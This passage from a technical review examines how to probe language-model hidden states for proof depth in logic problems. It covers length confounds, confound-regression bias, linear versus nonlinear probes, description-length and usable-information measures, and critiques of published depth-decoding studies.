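The two depths are equally common in the 200-problem set, so the uncertainty about depth starts at 1 bit. Knowing the length reduces it to 0.47 bits. If the hidden states determine the depth in the remaining cases, they add 0.47 bits, almost half of the total, even though accuracy rises by only 10 points.

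The measure must be restricted to a family of probes because the text of a problem fully determines its proof depth. A probe with unlimited computation could work out the depth from the text alone, so the hidden states would add nothing. With linear probes, the measure captures what the model's layers have made linearly decodable.

### A baseline as flexible as the probe

Even with the same type of probe for both inputs, hidden states can improve accuracy without adding any information beyond length. Suppose again that short, medium and long problems are equally common and that only the medium ones have depth 3. A linear probe on length alone then gets at most two thirds of them right. If the hidden states contain nothing but length, but one entry is high only for medium lengths, a linear probe that also receives them can reach 100 per cent, a gain of 33 points.

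A more flexible baseline prevents this. Researchers can replace the single length value with one entry per length bin, add products such as length times premise count, or train a small neural network on the surface features.

A baseline can also be too strong. If researchers fine-tune a language model on the full text of the problems, it may learn to find the proofs itself, as RoBERTa appears to have done to some extent in the work of Clark and colleagues. Adding hidden states would then not improve the baseline's predictions, even if those states encoded depth perfectly. To test for surface confounds, the baseline should combine surface features as flexibly as possible without carrying out the deductions.

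### Subtracting length from hidden states or labels

Confound regression is another common method. The researcher predicts each entry of the hidden states from length, usually with a linear regression, and subtracts the prediction. The probe then receives only what is left.

Snoek and colleagues found that regressing out a confound can push accuracy far below chance if the researcher fits the regression to the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts. Four problems are enough to reproduce the effect. Two short problems of equal length have depth 1, and two long problems of equal length have depth 3. The regression predicts the average entry for each length, which is 5 for the short problems and 9 for the long ones.

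| Problem | Depth | Original entry | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Short 2 | 1 | 6 | +1 |
| Long 1 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| Long 2 | 3 | 11 | +2 |

Suppose a probe trains on three of these problems and assigns the fourth to the depth with the nearer average.

1. With "Long 2" held out, the training averages are 0 for depth 1 and −2 for depth 3.
2. The held-out entry is +2, which is nearer to 0, so the probe answers "depth 1" and is wrong.
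3. The other three problems work out the same way, so the probe gets none of the four right. Guessing would get half of them right.

The error arises because the regression included the test problem when it was fitted. The fit made the entries for each depth average zero across all the problems, so if the training entries for one depth average below zero, the test entry for that depth must be above zero. The probe therefore learns a pattern that is reversed in the test data.

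A weaker version of the same effect occurs in real data, where length and depth do not coincide perfectly. Each hidden-state entry correlates slightly with depth by chance. Removing length from the whole data set brings these correlations closer to zero than they would be by chance, so a positive correlation in the training part tends to go with a negative one in the test part. In simulations with random features, accuracy fell further as the number of features and the confound's correlation with the label increased, reaching 0 per cent with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. Depth probes are highly vulnerable to this bias because hidden states can have several thousand entries and depth can correlate almost perfectly with length.

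Fitting the regression on the training part only, then applying it unchanged to the test part, solves this problem. With "Long 2" held out, the regression predicts 5 for the short problems and 7 for the remaining long one. After subtraction, both training averages are 0, so the probe can do no better than chance, which is the right result when length and depth coincide. On the brain scans, fitting the regression to the whole data set had pushed many scores below chance. With the corrected procedure, the classifiers predicted gender better than chance, though less well than before the subtraction. The journal version (2019) concludes that, of the methods tested, only this one appears to control for confounds properly.

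Researchers can also predict depth from length and train the probe on the residuals. Snoek and colleagues expected a similar bias if the regression uses the whole data set, but did not test this. In the original Prolog benchmark, the correlation of 0.97 means that length accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in depth, so there may be little left for the probe to predict.

Linear regression on the raw token count removes only the linear effect of length. In the Prolog benchmark, length grows roughly exponentially with depth, so much of the confound would remain.

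### Will a looped model's answer be correct?

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) combined conditional probing with a comparison within problems. Its probes predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Proof depth is a confound because models get deeper problems wrong more often.

The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it generated logic problems with the possible answers True, False and Unknown, and let it write out its reasoning. The probes read the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, averaged over tokens. Kirin excluded responses that stated an answer within those 48 tokens.

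On a first set of 599 questions, the hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. But a baseline using only proof depth and prompt length reached 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions with depths of 3 or 4 and fixed the analysis in advance. In addition to proof depth and prompt length, the new baseline included the correct answer and the numbers of variables, facts and rules.

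| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

With the question features in the baseline, the gain shrinks to about a third, and its interval includes zero. The result also depends on how the software grouped questions for cross-validation. Across 31 random groupings, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. Kirin calls the result unresolved. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were incorrect, too few for a precise estimate.

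The two rows also use different combined probes. For the first, Kirin compressed the hidden states and surface features together into a few components. The handful of surface features got almost no weight alongside 24,576 hidden-state values, so the combined probe scored the same as the one on hidden states alone. For the second, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and then added the surface features. A depth study that compresses both together could include length in its baseline and still fail to control for it.

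Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds every feature of the question fixed. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 such pairs, and a classifier using weighted word counts from the same text did so in 75 per cent. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 per cent of the time when the incorrect response stated its answer first, but only 52 per cent otherwise. The probe may mostly have detected that the model was about to answer too soon.

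A stronger text classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, also matched the probe across questions. Its AUROC was 0.770 on the first set and 0.701 on the second, compared with 0.758 and 0.683 for the probe. Much of the information was therefore available in the text, which included the reasoning the model had already written. A depth study can run the same comparison on the prompt alone, but a match would be hard to interpret if the text classifier had learned to solve the problems.

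### When a control removes depth itself

Two of the features in Kirin's baseline, proof depth and the correct answer, can be known only by solving the problem. They belong there because the target is correctness. In a study of depth, controlling for such features can remove the signal the researchers want to find.

In a simple chain, the number of rules a proof needs can't be controlled for because it equals the depth. A data set that holds it fixed contains only one depth. Adding it to the baseline in conditional probing doesn't help either, because the baseline alone would then predict depth perfectly and the gain would be zero whatever the model computes.

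Researchers cannot fix both the total number of premises and the number of irrelevant ones while varying depth, because deeper proofs need more premises. In a theory of 20 premises, a depth-1 chain leaves 18 irrelevant premises and a depth-5 chain leaves 14. Fixing the total is better for testing surface confounds, since a probe can detect the total from the text, whereas the number of irrelevant premises depends on the proof.

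Branching proofs let us separate depth from the number of rule applications. Dave's two proofs both use three applications, but one has depth 2 and the other depth 3. Longer proofs allow a wider range of depths. If no rule has more than two conditions and the proof uses each statement only once, seven rule applications can form a tree of depth 3 or a chain of depth 7. The tree starts from eight facts and the chain from only one, so the chain problem needs irrelevant premises to match the tree problem's length.

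A probe that distinguishes these two problems uses more than the number of rule applications. If a probe succeeds on problems of equal length but fails on this comparison, it may be detecting how many inferences a proof contains rather than how many must occur in sequence. That would still be information about the proof that input length alone could not provide.

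## Linear and nonlinear probes

Even if researchers hold every surface feature fixed, a probe can predict depth from the hidden states of a model that has inferred nothing. Suppose all theories are about Erin and use five properties: cold, rough, white, quiet and tall. There are then 5 possible facts and 20 possible rules with one condition. Suppose also that the hidden state has one entry for each of these 25 premises, which is 1 if the theory contains the premise and 0 otherwise, and five more entries that show which property the query is about. For the original Erin theory, the entries for the fact, the two rules and the query about "white" are 1, and the rest are 0. Nothing in the state records that Erin is rough, so the model has only copied its input.

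A neural network with enough layers can compute the depth from this state. To check whether round 1 derives "Erin is rough", one unit adds the entries for "Erin is cold" and "Cold people are rough", subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Its output is 1 only if the theory contains both premises. Other units do the same for the other rules, and further layers repeat the procedure for rounds 2, 3 and 4. The last layer finds the round in which the queried property first appeared. A researcher who used this network as a probe might conclude that the hidden state encodes proof depth, although the probe computed the depth from the premises.

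Training may not find these weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT could run forward chaining, but the BERT they trained learned statistical features instead. Hewitt and Liang point out, however, that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can in principle learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole input.

### The argument for linear probes

A linear probe only multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, so it seems too simple to make deductions. The argument for using one has three steps:

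1. A linear probe cannot compute proof depth from stored premises.
2. If it predicts depth, the hidden states must therefore contain more than the premises.
3. Whatever else they contain must come from deductions the model has made.

The two theories from the previous section show that step 1 can hold. Theory A leads from "cold" through "rough", "white" and "quiet" to "tall", and Theory B swaps "rough" and "quiet". "Erin is rough" has depth 1 in Theory A and depth 3 in Theory B, and the reverse is true of "Erin is quiet". Because the premises and the query have separate entries, a linear probe's score is the sum of a part for the theory ($a$ or $b$) and a part for the query ($r$ or $q$). The total score of the two deep problems is then the same as that of the two shallow ones:

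$$(a+q)+(b+r) = (a+r)+(b+q)$$

The probe would need both deep problems above some threshold and both shallow ones below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal. It can classify at most three of the four problems correctly.

This proof depends on how the hidden state stores the premises. If the state also had an entry for every combination of a query and a rule, a linear probe could recognise a depth-1 problem by the entry that pairs the query "rough" with the rule "cold people are rough". Untrained layers already produce thousands of random nonlinear combinations of their inputs. A linear probe on those combinations works like a wide nonlinear network whose first layer has random weights, so linear probes need an untrained-model baseline too.

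### Counting premises with a linear probe

Step 1 also fails on data sets where the number of premises rises with depth. A linear probe can count the premises by giving each of the 25 premise entries a weight of 1, so it could predict depth from a hidden state that contains only the premises.

Step 3 fails if the model has computed length, because its hidden states then contain more than a list of premises even though it has made no deductions.

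Pooling hidden states over many tokens makes counting easier. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 at the first token of every rule and 0 elsewhere. Summing that entry over all tokens gives the number of rules, although no single token's state contains that number. Averaging gives only the proportion of tokens that start a rule, but an average can still reveal prompt length. If every prompt starts with the same 20-token instruction and an entry is 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt and 0.1 in a 200-token prompt.

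Pooling can also let a probe count real deductions. If a model marks each provable statement at that statement's tokens, a linear probe on the summed states can predict depth from the number of marks, as long as deeper queries tend to come with more provable statements.

### More entries than training problems

A linear probe that separates two depths has one weight per entry of the hidden state, plus a constant. With 4,096 entries, it has 4,097 parameters, enough to fit any labels on 4,097 training problems unless their hidden states happen to be affinely dependent. Perfect accuracy on a training set of 3,000 problems would therefore be no evidence that the hidden states encode proof depth.

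Test problems reveal most of this memorisation, but only if they don't overlap with the training problems. RuleTaker contains several queries about each theory. If a theory's queries are split between the training and test sets, the probe can recognise the theory and predict a depth that is common for it. Researchers should keep all queries about a theory in the same set.

Nonlinear probes usually memorise more easily than linear ones. Hewitt and Liang limited this with very small hidden layers, fewer training examples or weight decay, which penalises large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

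### Depth that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can also fail when the model has computed depth. Suppose two entries of the hidden state take these values:

| Problem | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Product | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A, "Erin is rough" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory A, "Erin is quiet" | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Theory B, "Erin is rough" | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Theory B, "Erin is quiet" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

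The product of the entries gives the depth exactly, but no linear probe can classify all four problems. The model may have computed the depth and stored it as a product, or it may have computed nothing, with entry 1 identifying the theory and entry 2 identifying the query. Both interpretations fit the same vectors, so no probe trained on them can show which is correct.

A hidden state can also hold features that a linear probe cannot read cleanly, because linear decoding can require more dimensions than nonlinear decoding when several features are active at once. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* cites theoretical lower bounds on the number of dimensions needed. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features for nonlinear decoding, and almost with the square of that number for linear decoding in the worst case.

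A more powerful method has the opposite risk. The same paper uses the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the problem that, with sufficiently flexible mappings, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network cannot solve the task.

### Does the input already contain the answer?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a hidden state $R$:

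$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is an ideal observer's uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With six equally common depths, $H(T)$ is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits.

The model computes its hidden states from the text, so the states cannot have more mutual information with the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that different inputs never produce exactly the same hidden state, which means the text could in principle be recovered from the state. The states and the text then have the same mutual information with the label. For proof depth, this is the label's full 2.58 bits, because the theory and query determine the depth. The same would be true of the last token's state at every layer, and even of an untrained model that gives every problem a distinct state.

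A probe's measured performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the probed property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. They say that asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task poses a false dichotomy.

For proof depth, a researcher would learn nothing by following this recommendation, because the answer is known to be 2.58 bits before any probe is trained. The two models in the first section, one that makes deductions and one that encodes only length in its last hidden state, would differ in mutual information only if the second had discarded the premises. Pimentel and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about language, that perfect probes would reveal facts about the language but nothing about the representations.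 They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract information instead.

Their own scores partly measured ease of extraction, even though they trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information about the tags as fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. But BERT did better in only five languages, and for Turkish the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. The researchers attribute the cases where BERT did worse to limited training data.

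They also object to choosing probes by selectivity, because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The objection matters less for proof depth, since randomly generated theories contain little worth memorising. A later paper, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), argues that it makes no difference whether the control randomises the labels or the representations.

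### Measuring the effort of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states. Only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.1 bits when $p = 0.93$.

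Their online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe, so with two possible depths each label takes 1 bit. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They repeat this, retraining on all the blocks sent so far, until every label has been sent.

Here is an invented example with 1,600 problems of depth 1 or 3. One set of hidden states stores depth directly, while the other stores only the premises. A nonlinear probe eventually performs equally well on both:

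| Problems sent | Bits per label, depth stored | Total | Bits per label, premises stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.1 | 80 |
| **All** | | **260** | | **660** |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits. Both probes reach 0.1 bits per label in the last block, so measuring only final accuracy would show no difference between them. But the description length is 260 bits for the first set of states and 660 bits for the second, so depth was much easier to extract from the first.

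Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges directly for the information in the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses description-length probes, cites earlier evidence that online codes give tighter estimates. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the two codes gave similar results. They used a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo and compared real part-of-speech tags with Hewitt and Liang's random ones:

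| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the order of the first and second layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

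In another experiment, code length distinguished trained from randomly initialised layers more clearly than accuracy did. First-layer accuracy was 97.8 per cent for the trained model and 95.7 per cent for the random one, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. A study of proof depth could also compare code lengths if its untrained baseline is almost as accurate as the trained model.

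A probe can have a short code even when it relies on a confound. If problem length predicts proof depth almost perfectly and the hidden states encode length as a single number, a probe will learn the relationship from a few problems, so its code will be short. To rule out the length confound, researchers still need to use problems of equal length or compare the code length with that of a probe that receives only surface features.

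### Information that a given probe can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its example is an intercepted, encrypted message that in principle reveals the enemy's plans, although a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes its information usable, even though it adds no information in the classical sense.

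Conditional probing builds on their measure of usable information. Without surface features as a baseline, usable information is how many fewer bits per label the best probe in a family needs when given the hidden state.

In the four-problem example with Theories A and B, linear probes get zero usable information from the two entries. They can classify three of the four problems correctly, but any reduction in log loss on those three increases the loss on the fourth by at least as much. The best linear probe gives each depth a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit per label, the same as without the hidden state. If a later layer adds an entry containing the product of the two entries, usable information rises to 1 bit, while classical mutual information stays at 1 bit.

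This makes precise the idea that the model has done some of the computation. Its layers make information about depth readable by a linear probe, without creating any new information about it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test data sets, makes the same point about features in general. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding contains a lot of information but little of it is usable.

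Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the label, up to a constant factor, so a study that reports $R^2$ for a linear depth probe already measures usable information. They also bound the estimation error. For linear regression with weights of limited size, the bound halves when the number of problems quadruples. More complex families of probes generally need more data.

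Usable information measures how well the best probe in a family can predict proof depth, while description length also reflects how hard it is to find a good probe from limited data. In the example with 1,600 problems, nonlinear networks might be able to use the same amount of information from both sets of states, even though the code for one set is 400 bits longer.

### A probe that is not trained on labels

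*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* uses the model's own output weights instead of training a probe on labels. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority problems with up to 30 properties and depths of 0 to 6. The problems use symbols instead of English, and each token carries a tag for its role, such as fact or conclusion of a rule. All tokens of the problem can attend to one another, so a fact can receive information from a later rule.

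For provable queries, the depth label is the minimal proof depth. For unprovable ones, it is the number of forward-chaining rounds until nothing new follows. The researchers balanced provable and unprovable queries at every depth so that models could not use depth to predict the answer. They trained each model to answer directly and to write a forward-chaining proof, and prevented either output from drawing on the other.

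At the last layer, the model compares its hidden state with one vector for "provable" and another for "unprovable". The probe applies the same comparison to earlier layers:

1. It rotates the states of layer $\ell$ to match those of the last layer as closely as possible.
2. It normalises each rotated state as the model would before answering.
3. It multiplies the result by the two output vectors and turns the two scores into probabilities.

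The rotation matrix $R^{(\ell)}$ is the orthogonal matrix that minimises

$$\lVert H^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell)} - H^{(L)} \rVert_F$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ and $H^{(L)}$ contain the hidden states at layer $\ell$ and at the last layer for a sample of training problems. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the states but preserves all lengths and angles. The fit does not use any labels.

For an eight-layer model, the researchers plotted the probability of the correct answer at the query token after each layer. For a query of depth $n$, this probability settled at layer $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ if every rule had one condition, but only at layer $n$ if every rule had three.

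| Query depth | Layer, one condition per rule | Layer, three conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

The first pattern fits rule composition, which can halve a chain's length with each layer, and the second fits forward chaining. Composition takes more computation when rules have several conditions, because each combined rule can collect the conditions of the rules it was built from. If the same model uses both methods, no single depth label matches its computation on all problems.

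Statistical cues may explain part of the faster pattern. A two-layer model answered 85 per cent of depth-6 queries correctly when each rule had one condition, although even composition should need three layers. In another experiment, the researchers applied a single layer eight times. The answer settled before the sixth pass on depth-6 problems from the training generator, but at the sixth pass or later on Label-Priority problems, which the model had not seen in training.

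Adding layers greatly improved direct answers. These are accuracies on Label-Priority problems with up to 30 properties, in per cent:

| Layers | Direct, depths 0–6 | Written proof, depths 0–6 | Direct, depths 7–12 | Written proof, depths 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

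Models needed 48 layers for their direct answers to stay within one percentage point of written proofs at every depth up to 6. Adding attention heads instead did not close the gap. The same probe showed, as mentioned in the first section, that models with more layers mark intermediate statements more clearly as provable. This supports forward chaining over rule composition, which does not derive those statements. But forward chaining should need only about six layers for depth 6, and the researchers cannot fully explain why the models needed so many more.

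Without training, the probe cannot memorise labels or learn a new rule that converts length into an answer. It also reads the states in the format that the model uses for its own answer. However, the rotation is not completely neutral, because it has 32,640 free parameters for 256 entries and the researchers fit it to final states that encode the answer. If an early layer encoded only a surface feature that correlates with the answer, the best rotation might turn that feature towards "provable". Balancing reduced the correlation between rule count and answer from 0.277 to 0.019, but the number of rules that conclude the query still correlated with the answer at 0.131.

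The method cannot decode proof depth directly, because the model has output vectors for "provable" and "unprovable" but none for the numbers 0 to 6. Researchers can instead use it to find the layer at which an answer becomes readable, then test whether that layer varies with proof depth when length is fixed.

### Four probes for a depth study

A study of query depth should train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the hidden states, and one of each on the input embeddings. All four probes should use the same training and test problems, preferably matched for length and premise count. The nonlinear probe should also be able to learn depth from explicit lists of premises, because if it can't, its failure on hidden states is little evidence that they lack depth information.

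Summed embeddings are a fair baseline for word counts, but a nonlinear probe cannot make deductions from them. Theories A and B contain the same words the same number of times, so their sums are identical. The probe needs the embeddings in their original order, padded so that every problem has the same number of entries. This can produce hundreds of thousands of entries, so researchers may have to compress each embedding first.

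| Embeddings, linear | Embeddings, nonlinear | Hidden states, linear | Hidden states, nonlinear | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Surface features are enough to predict depth in these problems |
| Chance | High | Chance | High | The hidden states may only store the premises, leaving the deduction to the probe |
| Chance | High | High | High | The model has made depth, or something that correlates with it, linearly readable |
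| Chance | Chance | High | High | The same, and the nonlinear probe did not learn to predict depth from the text |
| Chance | Chance | Chance | High | Either the model encodes depth nonlinearly, or it has only organised the premises so that a probe can process them |
| Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | There is no evidence of depth at this token and layer, but it may be elsewhere or need more training data |

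The third and fourth patterns are the most encouraging, but they should still be compared with the untrained-model baseline, because random layers can also make nonlinear combinations of the premises linearly readable. Even if the probe does much better on the trained model, the model's layers may have computed something other than depth, such as the number of premises the proof needs.

Real scores will often fall between these patterns. Suppose a linear probe gets 70 per cent from the hidden states and a nonlinear probe gets 85. The extra 15 points could come from a nonlinear encoding of depth or from the probe doing some of the deduction itself. Learning curves can help to separate these explanations. If the nonlinear probe reaches 85 per cent after training on 500 problems with the hidden states but needs 50,000 with the embeddings, the model's layers probably carried out at least part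 of the deduction, since 500 problems are unlikely to be enough for the probe to learn all of it.

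## What three depth-decoding experiments have ruled out

Three published experiments have tried to read depth from the internals of language models, but none decodes query depth. Hou and colleagues classified premises by their height in the proof tree. Zhong and colleagues ranked the statements of a proof. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) decoded how far the nodes of a small tree are from its root.

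In each experiment, a single problem supplies several items with different labels, so the problem's length is little help in predicting which item is deepest. The remaining possible confounds are differences between the items, such as their wording, their position, or whether they repeat something in the prompt.

### Premise height in LLaMA's attention

Hou and colleagues studied LLaMA 7B, an open language model from 2023, on 1,024 randomly drawn ProofWriter problems. They tested it with four solved examples in the prompt and again after fine-tuning its attention weights on the task.

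The classifier's input was one number per premise and layer, measuring how much attention the query's tokens paid to the premise. Each number was computed by averaging attention over the heads and the premise's tokens, then taking the largest value among the query's tokens. The input excluded layers whose attention the model could do without. In the version with four examples, 19 of the 32 layers remained, so the classifier received 19 numbers for each premise.

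One nearest-neighbour classifier predicts whether each premise is necessary for the proof. Another receives only the necessary premises and predicts the height of each, which is 0 or 1 in a depth-1 proof. Both are scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes.

For comparison, Hou and colleagues ran the same procedure on LLaMA with random weights. They call this a control task, but it is an untrained-model baseline. With $F$ for the score on the trained model and $F_0$ for the score on the untrained one, they report

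$$S = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

A value of 0 means no improvement over the untrained model, and 1 means perfect classification. For theories of 24 premises, the four-example model had a height score of 90.51 per cent and the untrained model 51.77, so the normalised score is

$$\frac{90.51 - 51.77}{100 - 51.77} = \frac{38.74}{48.23} = 0.803$$

which matches the 80.32 per cent in the paper. These are results for the four-example model on depth-1 queries, in per cent:

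| Premises | Height, untrained | Height, trained | Height, normalised | Needed or not, normalised | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 (as reported) | – | 94.8 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 44.8 | 95.1 |
| 12 | 49.8 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 26.2 | 90.5 |
| 24 | 51.8 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 9.4 | 86.1 |

In the first row, with two premises, the untrained model also scores 100. The formula then gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, but the paper reports a normalised score of 100. An untrained model has not learned to deduce anything, so some difference in the form or position of the two premises must have been enough to separate them.

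### Facts at height 0, rules at height 1

A depth-1 query needs at least one fact and one rule, so a theory of two premises must contain one of each. In Hou and colleagues' example of a longer proof, the fact "Erin is cold" comes first and two rules follow. The parser in their published code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), builds the tree in the same way, with arrows from facts to the rule that uses them. So at depth 1, the premise at height 0 appears to always be a fact and the premise at height 1 a rule, an overlap the paper does not discuss.

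Facts and rules differ in length and wording. "Erin is cold" has three words, and "If someone is cold then they are rough" has eight. Suppose the query is "Erin is rough" and an attention head gives one unit of attention to every word that also occurs in the query. Two of the fact's three words match ("Erin" and "is"), as do two of the rule's eight ("is" and "rough"), so the average attention per word is 0.67 for the fact and 0.25 for the rule. A classifier could use these averages to tell the fact from the rule even if the model never connected the two.

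The untrained baseline does not rule out this explanation. A model with random weights has not learned to attend to matching words, so it could score near chance on larger theories while a trained model scores well by matching words.

The results for needed and unneeded premises also make wording a plausible explanation. With 24 premises, LLaMA's attention barely distinguishes needed premises from unneeded ones (9.4 per cent), yet it separates the two heights well (80.3 per cent). The heights may therefore be separated by a general difference between facts and rules, whether or not the proof needs them. Researchers could check this by applying the trained height classifier to unneeded premises. If it assigns unneeded facts to height 0 and unneeded rules to height 1, it has learned to recognise the type of premise.

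Hou and colleagues also trained the classifiers on growing sets of layers. The score for finding needed premises levelled off by layer 2, while the height score rose until the middle layers. They concluded that LLaMA first selects the useful premises and then works out the reasoning step. But each larger set includes all the earlier layers, so the height score could rise simply because the classifier has more inputs. A model that gradually separates facts from rules would also produce the same curve.

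Height scores also correlated with accuracy across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems each. The correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.27 for scores on finding the needed premises. However, accuracy and height scores are both lower for large theories than for small ones, so samples with more large theories would tend to score lower on both, which could explain part of the correlation. Repeating the analysis with a fixed number of premises would remove this confound.

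Two other tasks avoid the fact-or-rule problem. On school science questions, whose statements do not come from ProofWriter's templates, the normalised height score was 61.7 per cent for depth-1 proofs and 53.4 per cent for depth-2 proofs. These scores are lower but still well above zero, though other differences between the statements could contribute to them.

The other task used GPT-2, fine-tuned to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers. The $k$ smallest numbers are the leaves of the tree, and the $k$-th smallest is also its root. For $k = 8$, the height score was 50.5 per cent for an untrained GPT-2, 51.1 for the pretrained model and 97.0 after fine-tuning. All lists have the same length, and a number's place in the list is independent of its size, so neither length nor position can explain the result. But the root is also the answer, so the classifier could score well if the model attends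 to the answer just before writing it. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2's attention singles out the answer among the smaller numbers, but it does not test whether attention distinguishes a second step from a third.

### Statements appended to a theory

Zhong and colleagues' study, first published as *From Chains to DAGs*, has the strongest design of the three. They append each statement of a proof to the theory and train a linear probe to rank the statements by depth. They mainly test Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model with 40 layers.

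Ranking statements within one problem removes the theory's length and premise count as confounds. The appended statements all start at the same position, so a probe cannot rank them by position. It also cannot rank them by the answer to the query, because the query does not appear in the input and every statement in a proof is true given the theory.

The rank correlation between predicted and true depth is low in the earliest layers, rises quickly, peaks in the middle of the network and declines slightly towards the end. The charts do not give exact values, but the best correlation appears to be near 0.8. Larger Qwen3 models generally do better. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, further training after pretraining, either to follow instructions or to reason at length, makes little difference. Four models from other families, including Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-reasoning, show a similar pattern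 across layers.

Zhong and colleagues compare the probe with three baselines:

| Baseline | What changes | Result on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Node-only | The model reads the statement without the theory | Weak and nearly flat across layers |
| Bag of words | Word features replace the hidden states | Near chance |
| Shuffled labels | The depth labels are in random order | Near zero |

The node-only baseline, which leaves out the theory, is the most informative. If certain properties usually occurred late in proofs, a probe could guess a statement's depth from its words and would do equally well on this baseline. The baseline scored poorly, so the wording of a statement alone does not explain the main result. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the probe depends on hidden states that combine information from the whole theory.

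The theory matters, but a model can use it without making deductions. In the problem about Fiona, the theory contains the sentence "Fiona is cold" but none of the statements that the proof derives, such as "Fiona is green". When the model reads "Fiona is cold" a second time, its hidden states may encode the repetition. A probe that detects repetition can put the given fact first without any information about the rules.

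None of the baselines tests the repetition cue, which is whether a sentence already appeared in the theory. The node-only condition leaves out the theory, so it removes repetition along with any real inference. A bag of words does not record whether a whole sentence occurred earlier. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with repetition as well as with deduction.

### How far copying could take the probe

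The paper's counts of statement pairs can be used to estimate how much copying could contribute. The test set has 6,026 pairs whose depths differ by one level, 4,816 that differ by two, and 3,575, 2,342 and 1,145 that differ by three, four and five. These counts are close to the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, which a proof with one statement at each depth from 0 to 5 would produce. Most of the proofs therefore probably resemble Fiona's, with one given fact at depth 0 and five derived statements above it.

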